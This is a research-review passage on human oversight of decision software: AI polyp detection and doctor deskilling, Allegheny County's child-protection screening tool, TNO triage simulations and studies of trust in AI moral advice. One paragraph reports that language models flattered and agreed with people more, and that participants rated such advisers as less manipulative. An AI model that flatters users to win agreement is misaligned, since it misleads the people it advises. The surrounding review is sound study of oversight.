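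The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two thirds of the shortfall. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Nobody has explained the difference, and with so few doctors it may have nothing to do with sex. Rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest at the start, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

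Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected over-reliance on AI. Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months and suggested that they might only have changed their habits. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's green boxes might search less actively without them. Patients examined without AI would be affected the same way in either case, but a changed habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

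The fall may also have been mainly in less dangerous growths. Doctors found about 6 advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per 100 examinations both before and after AI arrived. Replying later to letters about the study, the researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said the field still had to establish whether the effect was real. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

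### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

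The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI before the final measurement, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using the software. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline confined to tiny adenomas. The result for experienced doctors is compatible with any change between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%.

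Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital in Yokohama that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. But doctors can improve through three years of ordinary practice, which could have masked some harm from AI.

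Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that in the Yokohama data, doctors found significantly more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that the software might distract them with trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* gave the counts as 31 without AI and 16 with it, and argued that the patients had probably differed, since cancers averaging 2 centimetres across are hard to overlook. That is plausible, but if hidden differences between patients can double the number of cancers, they could also conceal a modest loss of skill.

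Together, these studies suggest that a large, permanent loss of skill is unlikely among experienced doctors, at least over a few years. They do not rule out a smaller decline that lasts as long as doctors use AI.

### How a doctor's check on the software can disappear

Even a temporary decline matters for a centaur system, because it occurs when the doctor is supposed to be checking the machine. Rejecting a false alarm is relatively easy, since the software's box shows her where to look. But she has to search the whole picture herself to notice a polyp the software missed, and using the software gives her less reason to search. In an eye-tracking experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used AI.

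A higher detection rate can hide the loss of a doctor's skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor recognises 75% of the polyps on the screen and the software marks 90%. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 2.5%. If the doctor stops searching and only responds to the boxes the software draws, they miss 10%. That is still better than the 25% she missed before she had AI, even though she no longer catches any of the polyps the software misses.

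The doctor would be most needed where the software is weak. Evidence that AI helps find lesions is less consistent for sessile serrated lesions, which are often flat and can also lead to cancer, than for small adenomas. She would also be needed if a cyberattack or computer fault disabled the software. A doctor who doubts her own ability to spot lesions may hesitate to overrule the software. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, thought doctors might find it safer to agree with the AI than to defend overruling it if something went wrong.

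Some doctors think losing part of a skill can be acceptable. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots polyps, doctors can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each polyp. The surgeon Nabil Chehade gives a precedent in Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026). He once worried that young surgeons who learnt keyhole and robotic techniques would be unable to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says that years later, surgeons could deal with many of those complications using the newer techniques.

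The precedent applies only if polyp-detection software becomes good enough that hospitals no longer need doctors to catch the polyps it misses. Until then, a hospital that relies on doctors to catch them has to make sure they keep that skill.

### Remedies and their costs

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals have begun to add safeguards for doctors' skills and independent judgement. The most common proposal is for doctors to work regularly with the AI off. The main drawback is the risk to patients. In randomised trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points, so a doctor who turned it off for 100 of her 1,000 patients each year would find adenomas in about eight fewer people. Most of the missed adenomas would be small.

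Unaided sessions alone may not be enough to preserve doctors' skill. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still worked without it in 47% of the examinations studied, but their unaided detection fell. Unaided detection did not fall among the Yokohama doctors, who also worked both with and without AI. One possible problem is that after an ordinary unaided examination, nobody tells the doctor what she missed.

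The software could supply that feedback if it ran silently and showed its marks only after she had inspected a section of bowel. She would have to form her own opinion first, as the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD did, and could then go back for anything she missed. Inspecting every section twice could add up to ten minutes to an examination, so a clinic might do this for only some patients. Budzyń and two co-authors wrote in their reply that techniques that force people to think before accepting a machine's answer might help, but that few studies have tested how they affect patients' results.

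Simulators put no patients at risk, though hospitals have to pay for the equipment and the doctors' time. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which beginners who trained intensively on simulators did better with real patients, and in which skills learned on simulators lasted several months. They regard simulators as a supplement to ordinary training. Research on beginners does not show whether simulators preserve an experienced doctor's ability to spot polyps.

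Hospitals need to test doctors without AI to find out whether any of this works. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking each doctor's results separately with and without AI. But detection rates are too crude a measure for this. A hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations by a single doctor before the change and 820 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall as large as the Polish one. The Polish doctors averaged 34 each in three months, so the second set alone would take about six years.

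Testing doctors on recorded colonoscopies in which experts had already marked every polyp would take far less time. Hospitals could also use software to assess technique from video, and Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) describes a program that does this. But a hospital that relied on such a program would be using one AI system to decide whether its doctors were fit to check another, so people would need to verify some of the scores.

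### Trainees who start with AI

Trainees who have always had AI may never acquire a skill that experienced doctors can lose and perhaps recover. In a letter published alongside van de Sande's, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that trainees may learn to look for the software's marks instead of polyps. Early training matters because, as Orzeszko and colleagues note, doctors' detection rates rarely improve once training ends.

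A study in Kraków by Orzeszko and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. Three doctors trained with AI and three without it, each performing at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then examined each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and sessile lesions in 12.5%, compared with 7.1%. They also seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, though many of those times were missing. The researchers think that checking frequent alerts, including false ones, taught the AI-trained doctors to look carefully.

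This study is weaker than its 6,000 patients suggest, because it compares two groups of only three doctors each. In earlier research, trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so a five-point gap could easily reflect who was in each group or who taught them. The Norwegian trial found no lasting benefit. Its seven less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. The remaining gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few of the final examinations.

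None of these doctors had learnt entirely from software. The Norwegians had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and the Kraków trainees had human supervisors. To study trainees who depend on AI throughout, researchers would need to randomly assign beginners to different kinds of training and test them all without AI several years later.

Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend AI-free sessions for trainees, formal tests of competence, and specific teaching on serrated polyps and early cancers. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, an American hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. Training programmes could also use AI as a tutor by asking trainees to mark polyps on a recording before they see the software's boxes, but they would still need teachers who can recognise what the software missed.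 Trainees find more adenomas when their supervisors are good at finding them, so a hospital that lets its senior doctors' skills decline may also produce weaker trainees.

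## Child protection screening in Allegheny County

At the child welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, staff hear what a caller says about a child, while a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) analyses government records about the family. A supervisor then decides whether to send an investigator. The staff and the program start with different information. In a colonoscopy, by contrast, the doctor looks at the same picture as the software, so she has less to add as the software improves.

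State law requires an investigation whenever a caller alleges abuse as the statute defines it. The tool affects decisions on the other reports, mostly of neglect, which staff may dismiss. The county's Department of Human Services makes more than 80 decisions a day (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). Its director, Erin Dalton, said the county uses the tool because its reviews of serious abuse or neglect cases often found an earlier call that staff had screened out (WITF, *computer program aimed at predicting child abuse debated*, 2021).

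Before the tool arrived in August 2016, staff could look up a family's records but had little guidance on how to use them. They dismissed about a quarter of the highest-risk reports and investigated almost half of the lowest-risk ones. These risk levels are the tool's own ratings, so the figures show only that staff decisions often differed from them.

### What the tool predicts and what screeners see

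For each child in a household, the AFST estimates the chance that, if the county investigates, a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues built the second version, which they describe in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). They started with 45,801 records of children whose families the county had investigated, and 451 variables about the people involved. The data came from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records. They then used LASSO, a statistical method that drops variables that add little to a prediction, to reduce the 451 variables to 126. Given one child whom a court later removed and one who stayed at home, the model ranked the removed child higher about 76% of the time.

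The model's output becomes a score from 1 to 20, with about 5% of the children in the historical data at each number. A 20 therefore means that a child is among the 5% most likely to be removed, but it doesn't say how likely that is. A screener who wanted to weigh a missed case against a needless investigation would need the probability. She sees one result for the whole household, based on the child with the highest score:

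| Highest score | Ages of the children | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol", no number | Investigate |
| 1–12 | All 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", no number | Do not investigate |
| Any other case | Any | The number | None |

Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. Vaithianathan and colleagues report that a supervisor who dismisses a high-risk report has to justify it in writing. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) write in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that investigating a low-risk family needs no special approval. The county has thus made a value judgement by making it easier to investigate a family needlessly than to risk missing a child in danger.

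The tool is still in use. In October 2026, Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* described it in the present tense without giving a version number. The latest version that Rittenhouse and colleagues describe is the third, which came into use in 2019.

### Seventeen months of faulty scores

From August 2016 to December 2017, a fault in the first version of the model caused some database queries to return zeros, so it calculated scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether staff noticed when a score was wrong. They recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with those screeners had seen in 11,802 reports where staff were free to decide. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

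Staff investigated 66% of the reports that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those that it flagged by mistake. Many of the wrongly flagged families might have been investigated without the flag, since staff investigated about 45% of all the reports they had discretion over. Some of their correct scores were probably also just below the cut-off.

Staff were much better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. When a family's correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the displayed score made little difference to how often staff investigated. Investigators, who never see the score, opened cases for more than half of the underscored families they visited in the 11-to-15 group, compared with 15% of the others.

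These results show little sign of automation bias, and the way the office worked helps to explain why. Screeners could open the county's records themselves and find the history that the model had missed, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable second source of information. Screeners had also learnt the job before the tool existed. A caseworker normally made her own recommendation before running the tool, much like the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD.

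The study may make the staff's decisions look better than they were, because some recalculated scores used details that the county had updated after the call, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. If investigations produced those updates, the recalculated scores would agree with the staff's decisions partly because those decisions had affected the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such updates mattered much less than the zeros.

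Screeners apparently corrected individual scores without realising that the system had a fault. An office that relies on overrides to catch errors therefore also needs someone to check the model's inputs against the source records.

Newer staff may also be worse at catching errors. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. This doesn't show that the newer workers made worse decisions, since the scores are usually informative. But if they rely on the score because they have never worked without it, the office will lose some of its protection against faulty scores as senior staff leave.

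### What the caller's account adds

A hotline screener has some evidence that the model lacks, unlike the radiologists, who looked at the same X-ray as the AI. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors in 2021 for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), and saw several cases in which the details of a report changed the decision.

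In one case, a friend reported a mother of four for using drugs and neglecting her children. The score was 11, which the caseworker considered low. But some of the children were young, one had recently been truant, and the caller described serious dental problems. The caseworker recommended an investigation because of the combination, and said one or two of these concerns alone would not have been enough.

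In another case, the score was 20, the highest possible, because the family had a long history with the county. The caseworker wanted to dismiss the report because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have achieved nothing. The family may well have been high-risk, as the model predicted, but the caseworker was judging whether a visit would help.

The staff did not always understand the tool they were correcting. One caseworker said that the score did not reflect the allegation, even if a father had killed a mother in front of their children. That was true of the first version, but the second had included allegations since 2018. A screener who thinks the score leaves out the allegation may count it twice, once through the score and once in her own assessment. Another caseworker thought that being on welfare raised a family's score, although the second version had also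 dropped public benefit records. She may still have been partly right, because the model used public behavioural health records, and people with private insurance often see private therapists. Allegheny County DHS acknowledges that staff had received training but understood little about how the tool calculated its scores. In 2024, eight years after the launch, it was still planning a training module for new staff on how the tool works.

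Screeners elsewhere reason in similar ways. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to history and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it. It is unclear from the transcripts alone whether this was good judgement or a convenient excuse.

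An experiment in Larimer County, Colorado, gives better evidence that combining staff and software helps children. Grimon and Mills, in *Better Together?* (2025), randomly varied whether staff could see a similar tool's score. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when staff had the score, apparently because staff could then concentrate on other important parts of the allegation. Like MASAI, the experiment had no group in which the software decided alone, so it doesn't show whether staff with the score did better than the software would have done by itself.

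### Racial disparities in the scores and in the decisions

Cheng and colleagues estimated which families Allegheny County would have investigated between August 2016 and May 2018 if it had used the score alone, assuming that every child with a score of 15 or more would prompt an investigation. They compared the result with staff's actual decisions. After the county told them that some of their data contained errors and supplied a corrected set, they published new results in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table uses the corrected data to show the share of children whose families would have been investigated under the score alone and the share whose families were investigated, with the originally published gap for comparison.

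| | Black children | White children | Gap, in points | Gap as first published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 20 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 9 |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 11.3 |

Staff using the tool therefore made decisions with a much smaller racial gap than if they had followed the score alone. Most of those interviewed said they did not base their decisions on race. They thought the tool gave too high a score to families with a long history with public agencies, so they gave those scores less weight. Black families more often have such a history. Some staff also allowed for the possibility that callers report Black families more readily.

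The cut-off of 15 probably exaggerates the difference. Cheng and colleagues chose it partly because using the score alone would then have led to about as many investigations as staff carried out. But in the corrected data, it would have led to investigations of 59% of Black and white children combined, compared with 47% for staff. The stricter cut-off for mandatory investigation would have flagged 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That gap of 11.7 points is still wider than the staff's, but by much less than at the cut-off of 15.

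The correction also reversed a result about accuracy. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if a court removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a dismissal as correct if neither happened. In the first analysis, the score alone was correct for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. The corrected figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. The measure was also poor because an investigation makes removal more likely, which makes the decision to investigate more likely to count as correct.

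The county objects to the comparison itself, since it never meant the tool to decide alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues likewise call the exercise "purely theoretical" and compare decisions before and after the tool's introduction. Two of the three, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped to build the AFST, as they disclose. They found that among families with similar scores and similar reports, staff had been 5.9 percentage points more likely to investigate when a Black child was involved. The tool reduced this gap by 2.7 points, or 46%. Without those adjustments, the gap fell by only 2 points from 10.9. (These figures are from the 2023 working paper. A journal accepted a revised version, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026), in May 2026.)

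Both findings can be true, since the score alone can produce a wide gap and still help staff treat similar families more alike. Allegheny County DHS is right that the before-and-after comparison is the relevant one for judging the tool as the county uses it. But Cheng and colleagues' comparison matters to anyone considering removing the staff to save money, or who wants to know what would happen if staff stopped disagreeing with the score.

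Among the highest-scoring families, the gap fell by 83%, and Rittenhouse and colleagues' data suggest that this happened mainly because staff investigated more white families rather than fewer Black families. Whether that was an improvement depends on whether the additional investigations protected children, and the researchers make no claim about that.

### What screeners cannot correct

The county wants to know which children are in danger, but the model predicts which children a court will remove from their homes. Removal depends partly on danger, but also on who reports a family, what an investigator thinks of the home, and what a judge decides. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge "valid concerns" that such a model may predict the system's response instead of the underlying risk. On its current web page, the county nevertheless says that the score estimates the likelihood of "harm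 within two years" and doesn't mention removal. A screener who takes that description literally will trust the score too much.

To check that the score also reflects harm, the developers linked it to records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. Children with a high-risk report had 1.73 times the odds of later needing hospital care for an injury. But the ratio was 1.41 for Black children and 1.89 for other children, so a high-risk flag was a weaker sign of injury for Black children. The 46% figure depends on treating Black and white families with equal scores as equally risky, and this difference weakens the case for doing so.

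The developers also looked at hospital visits for cancer, which abuse does not cause, and found no clear association with high-risk reports overall. Among children who were not Black, however, those with a high-risk report had 1.68 times the odds of such a visit. This may be due to chance, or flagged families may use the hospital more, in which case hospital use would explain part of the link between high-risk reports and injuries.

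The county's records also have gaps. A parent who gets addiction treatment through a public programme leaves a record with the county, whereas one who pays for a private clinic may leave none. A screener can discount a poor family's high score if she thinks it mostly reflects the use of public services. She can't make the opposite correction for a richer family whose score is too low, because neither she nor the model has the private clinic's records.

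Removing a suspect variable doesn't always help. The county said that in the first version of the model, receiving public benefits went with a lower score for 45% of families, so removing those records could have raised some poor families' scores. The developers did remove them, because the data had changed over time and no longer matched the data used to build the model.

A poor target is also hard to notice from individual calls. Before the tool was introduced, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screeners learned what happened to the families they had screened only in rare cases, such as a child's death. In 2024, the county planned to tell screeners when their overrides improved or weakened performance. If the county measures performance by removals, this feedback will teach screeners to predict removals too and make them less able to correct the model's main flaw.

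The model's developers can change its target, and have done so once. The first version also predicted whether someone would report a dismissed family again, and displayed whichever of the two scores was higher. Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped the second prediction because repeated calls could come from a custody dispute, and because reporting was the stage at which Black children were most overrepresented. Screeners had also found that many high-scoring cases did not seem to need investigation. Their experience helped correct the target only because the developers changed the model for everyone.

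### Who answers for a decision

The county chose what the tool predicts together with the researchers it hired, who were led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. County leaders set the rules for using the scores and have changed them several times, partly in response to staff. They also commissioned an ethical review, which found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than previous methods. It is therefore unusually easy to tell who is responsible for these choices. De-Arteaga and colleagues also praise the county for disclosing the faulty scores.

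Responsibility for a single decision falls on the supervisor. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors overrode the mandatory flag for 21% of the children who had one, so they had real power to refuse. They could also consult the family's records and their colleagues. But if a child comes to harm after an override, the supervisor's written reasons are on file, whereas a needless investigation rarely leads to a review. Interviews that Allegheny County DHS summarises suggest that this affects decisions, since some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. A supervisor could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the effects of a cut-off that someone else chose.

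Families have much less power than supervisors. A judge has to order a removal, so a family can argue against it in court, but it has no similar opportunity before an investigation. It also cannot challenge the score, because the county does not share scores outside the screening office. This secrecy has a good purpose, since an investigator who knew that a family had scored 20 might expect to find neglect. But it also prevents a parent from pointing out that the county's records confuse her with someone else. The county said in *Allegheny County Department of Human Services Response to Independent Reviews* (2020) that anyone could request the model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each variable counts. An expert could use the weights to examine the tool in general, but a parent would still not know which facts about her had gone into her score.

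In 2022, researchers held discussions with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, and found mostly negative views of such tools. Allegheny County DHS answers that many of the concerns did not appear justified, and notes that nobody had shown the participants the evidence that racial gaps had narrowed. That evidence might have reassured some of them about bias, but it would not have answered those who thought the county should give the money to families instead, because their objection was about values. Participants also wanted affected families to have more say in how agencies use these tools. Families would have the most influence while the county is choosing the target and the cut-offs, since a parent can't change her score once someone has called the hotline.

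## Simulated emergencies in which people keep the moral decisions

A supervisor at the Allegheny County hotline can look at every report before deciding what to do, but in an emergency, cases may arrive too fast for that. Software could instead handle the routine cases and pass only those that raise a moral question to people. TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, tested this arrangement and two alternatives in a simulation of a hospital during a pandemic.

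TNO's researchers wanted to know which arrangement gives people "meaningful human control", a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. The term has no agreed definition, but it usually means that people understand a system well enough, and have enough time, to influence what it does.

### Three ways to share triage

In the simulation, someone playing a doctor has to send each patient to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. There are too few beds, and patients get worse while they wait, so time spent on one can harm another. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) compares three designs:

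- **Advice:** The software recommends a place for each patient and shows the chances of survival. The person makes every decision.
- **Division:** The software passes morally sensitive cases to the person and decides the rest. The person can change who handles any patient.
- **Supervision:** The software decides every case, using moral preferences that the person stated beforehand. The person can watch and ask for explanations but cannot intervene, and can only revise the preferences for next time.

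All three belong to a set of "team design patterns" that an earlier TNO paper, *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams*, proposed as a common language for such arrangements. The software followed simple fixed rules, so the experiments test ways of sharing work rather than how capable AI is.

Seven health professionals took part in November 2020. Each sorted 16 patients alone and then 16 more with each design, except for one who missed the division design because of a technical fault. The order was always the same, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison. The researchers relied mainly on interviews.

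Five of the seven ranked the advice design first. One liked it because "I as a human could make the actual moral decision". But although the professionals had the final decision in every case, many changed their minds when the advice differed from their own opinion, because they took it to represent what doctors generally do. "All those other doctors probably know best," one said. The advice actually reflected the majority view of ten people without medical expertise, who had sorted the patients as if beds were unlimited. Few of the professionals read the software's explanations, because they felt they had no time. A Radboud University thesis, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, similarly found that people who received biased triage advice without explanations neither noticed the bias nor made up for it.

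The division design felt faster, and all the participants valued being able to overrule the software. But most found it hard to keep track of the hospital, because any bed the software filled was no longer free for their own patients. Two participants left patients with the software because reading its reasons took too long.

Everyone disliked the supervision design. None of the seven professionals felt that stating their preferences in advance had given them control, even when they could see the software following those preferences. People can have control without feeling it, but those who don't feel it may stop paying attention. Four of the seven said they had little motivation to supervise.

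### Measuring human control

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify control. In February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared running out of beds, they ran an experiment with 21 people who had no medical background. Each participant first worked alone, then used the three designs in random order.

| Kind of control | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
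| Subjective | How participants rated their overview, time pressure and decisions | No significant difference between designs |
| Normative | Share of decisions that followed the triage guidelines | Highest with division, then advice; supervision no better than working alone |
| Moral | Match between decisions and the participant's stated preferences | About zero in every design |

More of the simulated patients survived with advice or division than with supervision. According to the paper's abstract, participants in the first two conditions "were able to exercise more control", but only the guideline measure supports this.

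That measure has its own problems. An experienced ambulance nurse judged whether each decision followed the guidelines, considering one patient at a time and without knowing how many beds were free. A participant who saved the last intensive-care bed for someone sicker could lose marks for good planning. In the supervision design, the software also replaced the guidelines' values for age and profession with the participant's own, if the participant had any, so some of its departures from the guidelines may have come from using the participant's values.

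The researchers accept that the moral measure failed, and suspect that a short questionnaire did not make people think hard about their values. Their data contain another sign of failure. In the supervision design, the software applied each participant's preferences by formula, so a working measure should have given its decisions a positive score, but they scored −0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. The experiment therefore suggests that dividing the cases helps people follow guidelines, but it can't show whether they kept control of the moral decisions.

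### How software picks out the moral cases

In the division design, software has to recognise a moral decision before it can pass it to a person. Van der Waa and colleagues argue that recognising such decisions is easier than making them. For example, software can detect that two patients need the same bed without being able to decide who should get it.

Their software recognised little else. It passed patients on when two had the same score and only one bed was left. The version that Van den Bosch and colleagues used passed on patients whose scores were within 0.5 of each other. It also alerted the participant when a shortage of beds forced it to give someone less care than the score called for. (Their abstract has the human assigning patients to the software, but the appendix shows that the software made the first division.)

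Applying the rules to the two example patients in the appendix shows how a person can end up with no part in a decision. Suppose a participant has said that older patients, women, married people and health workers should have priority when beds are scarce. The software averages the points for five characteristics and adds the result to a score for symptoms.

| | Single male librarian, 28 | Married female nurse, 62 |
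|---|---|---|
| Symptoms (moderate) | 2 | 2 |
| Fitness (low) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Age | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Profession | −1 | +1 |
| Gender | −1 | +1 |
| Marital status | −1 | +1 |
| Sum of the five characteristics, divided by 5 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Final score | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Place | Home | Ward |

A patient needs a score of 2 for the ward and 3 for intensive care. The software therefore sends the librarian home and gives the nurse a bed, although they are equally ill and equally fit. It flags neither patient, because their scores are 1.4 apart and each gets the care that matches their score. It would send the librarian home even if the ward had empty beds, although the questionnaire covered only shortages of intensive-care beds.

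If the participant had expressed no preferences, the software would have used the guidelines' values. The librarian would have scored 2.0, enough for the ward, and the nurse 1.8, or 2.0 if she had caught the virus at work. Those scores are close enough that the software would have passed both patients to the participant. Because the participant had stated her values in advance, the patients' scores were so far apart that the software did not pass the decision to her.

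She could still notice the librarian and take his case back, but she is busy with the patients the software assigned to her, and without a flag she has no particular reason to look. Some staff at US Central Command were in a similar position when they expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence.

Designers could add a flag for any patient whose place changes because of age, gender, family or profession. This would have flagged the nurse, who would have scored 1.9 and been sent home if only symptoms and fitness had counted. But the software cannot separate moral cases from routine ones without relying on someone's view of what morality covers. This flag would treat profession as a moral matter and fitness as a medical one, which is disputable because ranking patients by fitness can disadvantage disabled people.

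Another approach is to ask many people. For a simulated firefighting robot, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, had 54 people rate how morally sensitive various decisions were, and fitted formulas to the ratings. One formula covers sending a firefighter in to rescue a critically injured victim. If the building is hotter than the safety limit and the victim is far from the source of the fire, it gives:

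moral sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building may collapse

With 30 minutes left, the decision scores 4.97 on a scale from 0 to 6. One version of the software passed decisions that scored above 3.5 to a person, and a more autonomous version passed only those above 5. The more autonomous version would therefore decide whether to risk a firefighter's life.

On average, the raters had become uncomfortable with a machine deciding at a score of about 4.2. When 72 other people worked with the robot, they took back only 27% of the decisions between 4.2 and 5 that the more autonomous version kept, so the right to overrule it did little to correct a threshold that was too high. They intervened more often when the robot listed the possible consequences of each option, which suggests that some had not realised what was at stake. Only 53% noticed any difference between the two versions,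 although one passed 71% of decisions to them and the other 19%.

Language models can recognise far more than these formulas. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave eight models 1,000 short moral cases, then added irrelevant stories, details or chat histories. The number of moral features the models listed often changed, but the meaning of the lists stayed much the same. This is encouraging for emergencies, where important facts come mixed with unimportant ones. But a model that misses the same feature every time would also pass the test. The models were also asked to look for moral features, whereas triage software would have to detect a moral problem in what looks like a routine case.

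### Whom people trust and whom they follow

*Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, April 2022), published before the release of ChatGPT, reported how people responded to human and AI experts in moral decisions. Its 428 online participants played drone operators who either delivered gas masks after a chemical explosion or shot down a terrorist's drone where the wreckage could kill bystanders. In one example, an operator could choose an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87 or a 48% chance of saving 92, which would save about 28, 44 and 44 people on average. Arithmetic alone doesn't settle whether a fairly safe rescue of fewer people is better than a riskier attempt to save more.

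Each participant made four decisions with a supposed human expert and four with a supposed AI expert, and had 30 seconds for each. For some participants the experts gave advice, and for others they made the decision unless the participant vetoed it. The researchers scripted both experts and made their advice equally good, so the results reflect the experts' reputations rather than their abilities.

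Participants trusted the human more morally, with an average rating of 5.00 out of 7 against 4.46 for the AI. Many said that words such as "sincere" did not fit an AI. They rated the AI as more capable, at 5.66 against 5.15 for the human. In the first two decisions they followed both experts about equally often. In the last two they followed the AI slightly more often despite trusting it less morally, perhaps because the choices looked like calculations. They rejected the human's choice 46% of the time and the AI's 39% in the third decision, and 43% and 38% in the fourth. Whether the expert advised or decided made no significant difference to trust or to how often participants followed the expert.

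### Whether people judge better than language models

TNO's designs reserve moral decisions for people partly on the assumption that people are better at them. To test this assumption, researchers need to distinguish whether moral advice is right from how highly people rate it. Even an adviser who is right may lack the rightful authority to decide.

People's ratings of moral advice are a weak measure of its quality. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants received identical advice, labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a human moral adviser. Those who followed advice that came with an argument rated it more plausible when it was labelled as ChatGPT's (4.31 out of 6, against 3.79), but they rated the adviser's moral authority lower (2.79, against 3.19). Because the wording was the same, neither difference can reflect the quality of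 the reasoning.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) used real conversations about a donation. Participants found language models more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers. The models also flattered and agreed with people more, and participants thought advisers who did this were less manipulative, so a high rating may partly be a reward for agreement. Donations were about the same whether people had advice from a model, from a person or from nobody. (Only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, which makes the comparison less clean.)

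It is much harder to test whether advice is right, because philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have objectively correct answers. Researchers instead assess things such as agreement with experts or sound reasoning. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025) found that language models generally did better than non-expert people by such standards on the usual written dilemmas. They scored, among other things, how well each respondent identified the relevant features, weighed them and noticed missing information. But they warned that these dilemmas make the models look better than they are, because the writer has already removed most of what doesn't matter. The stable results on cluttered cases in 2026 reduce that concern but don't rule it out.

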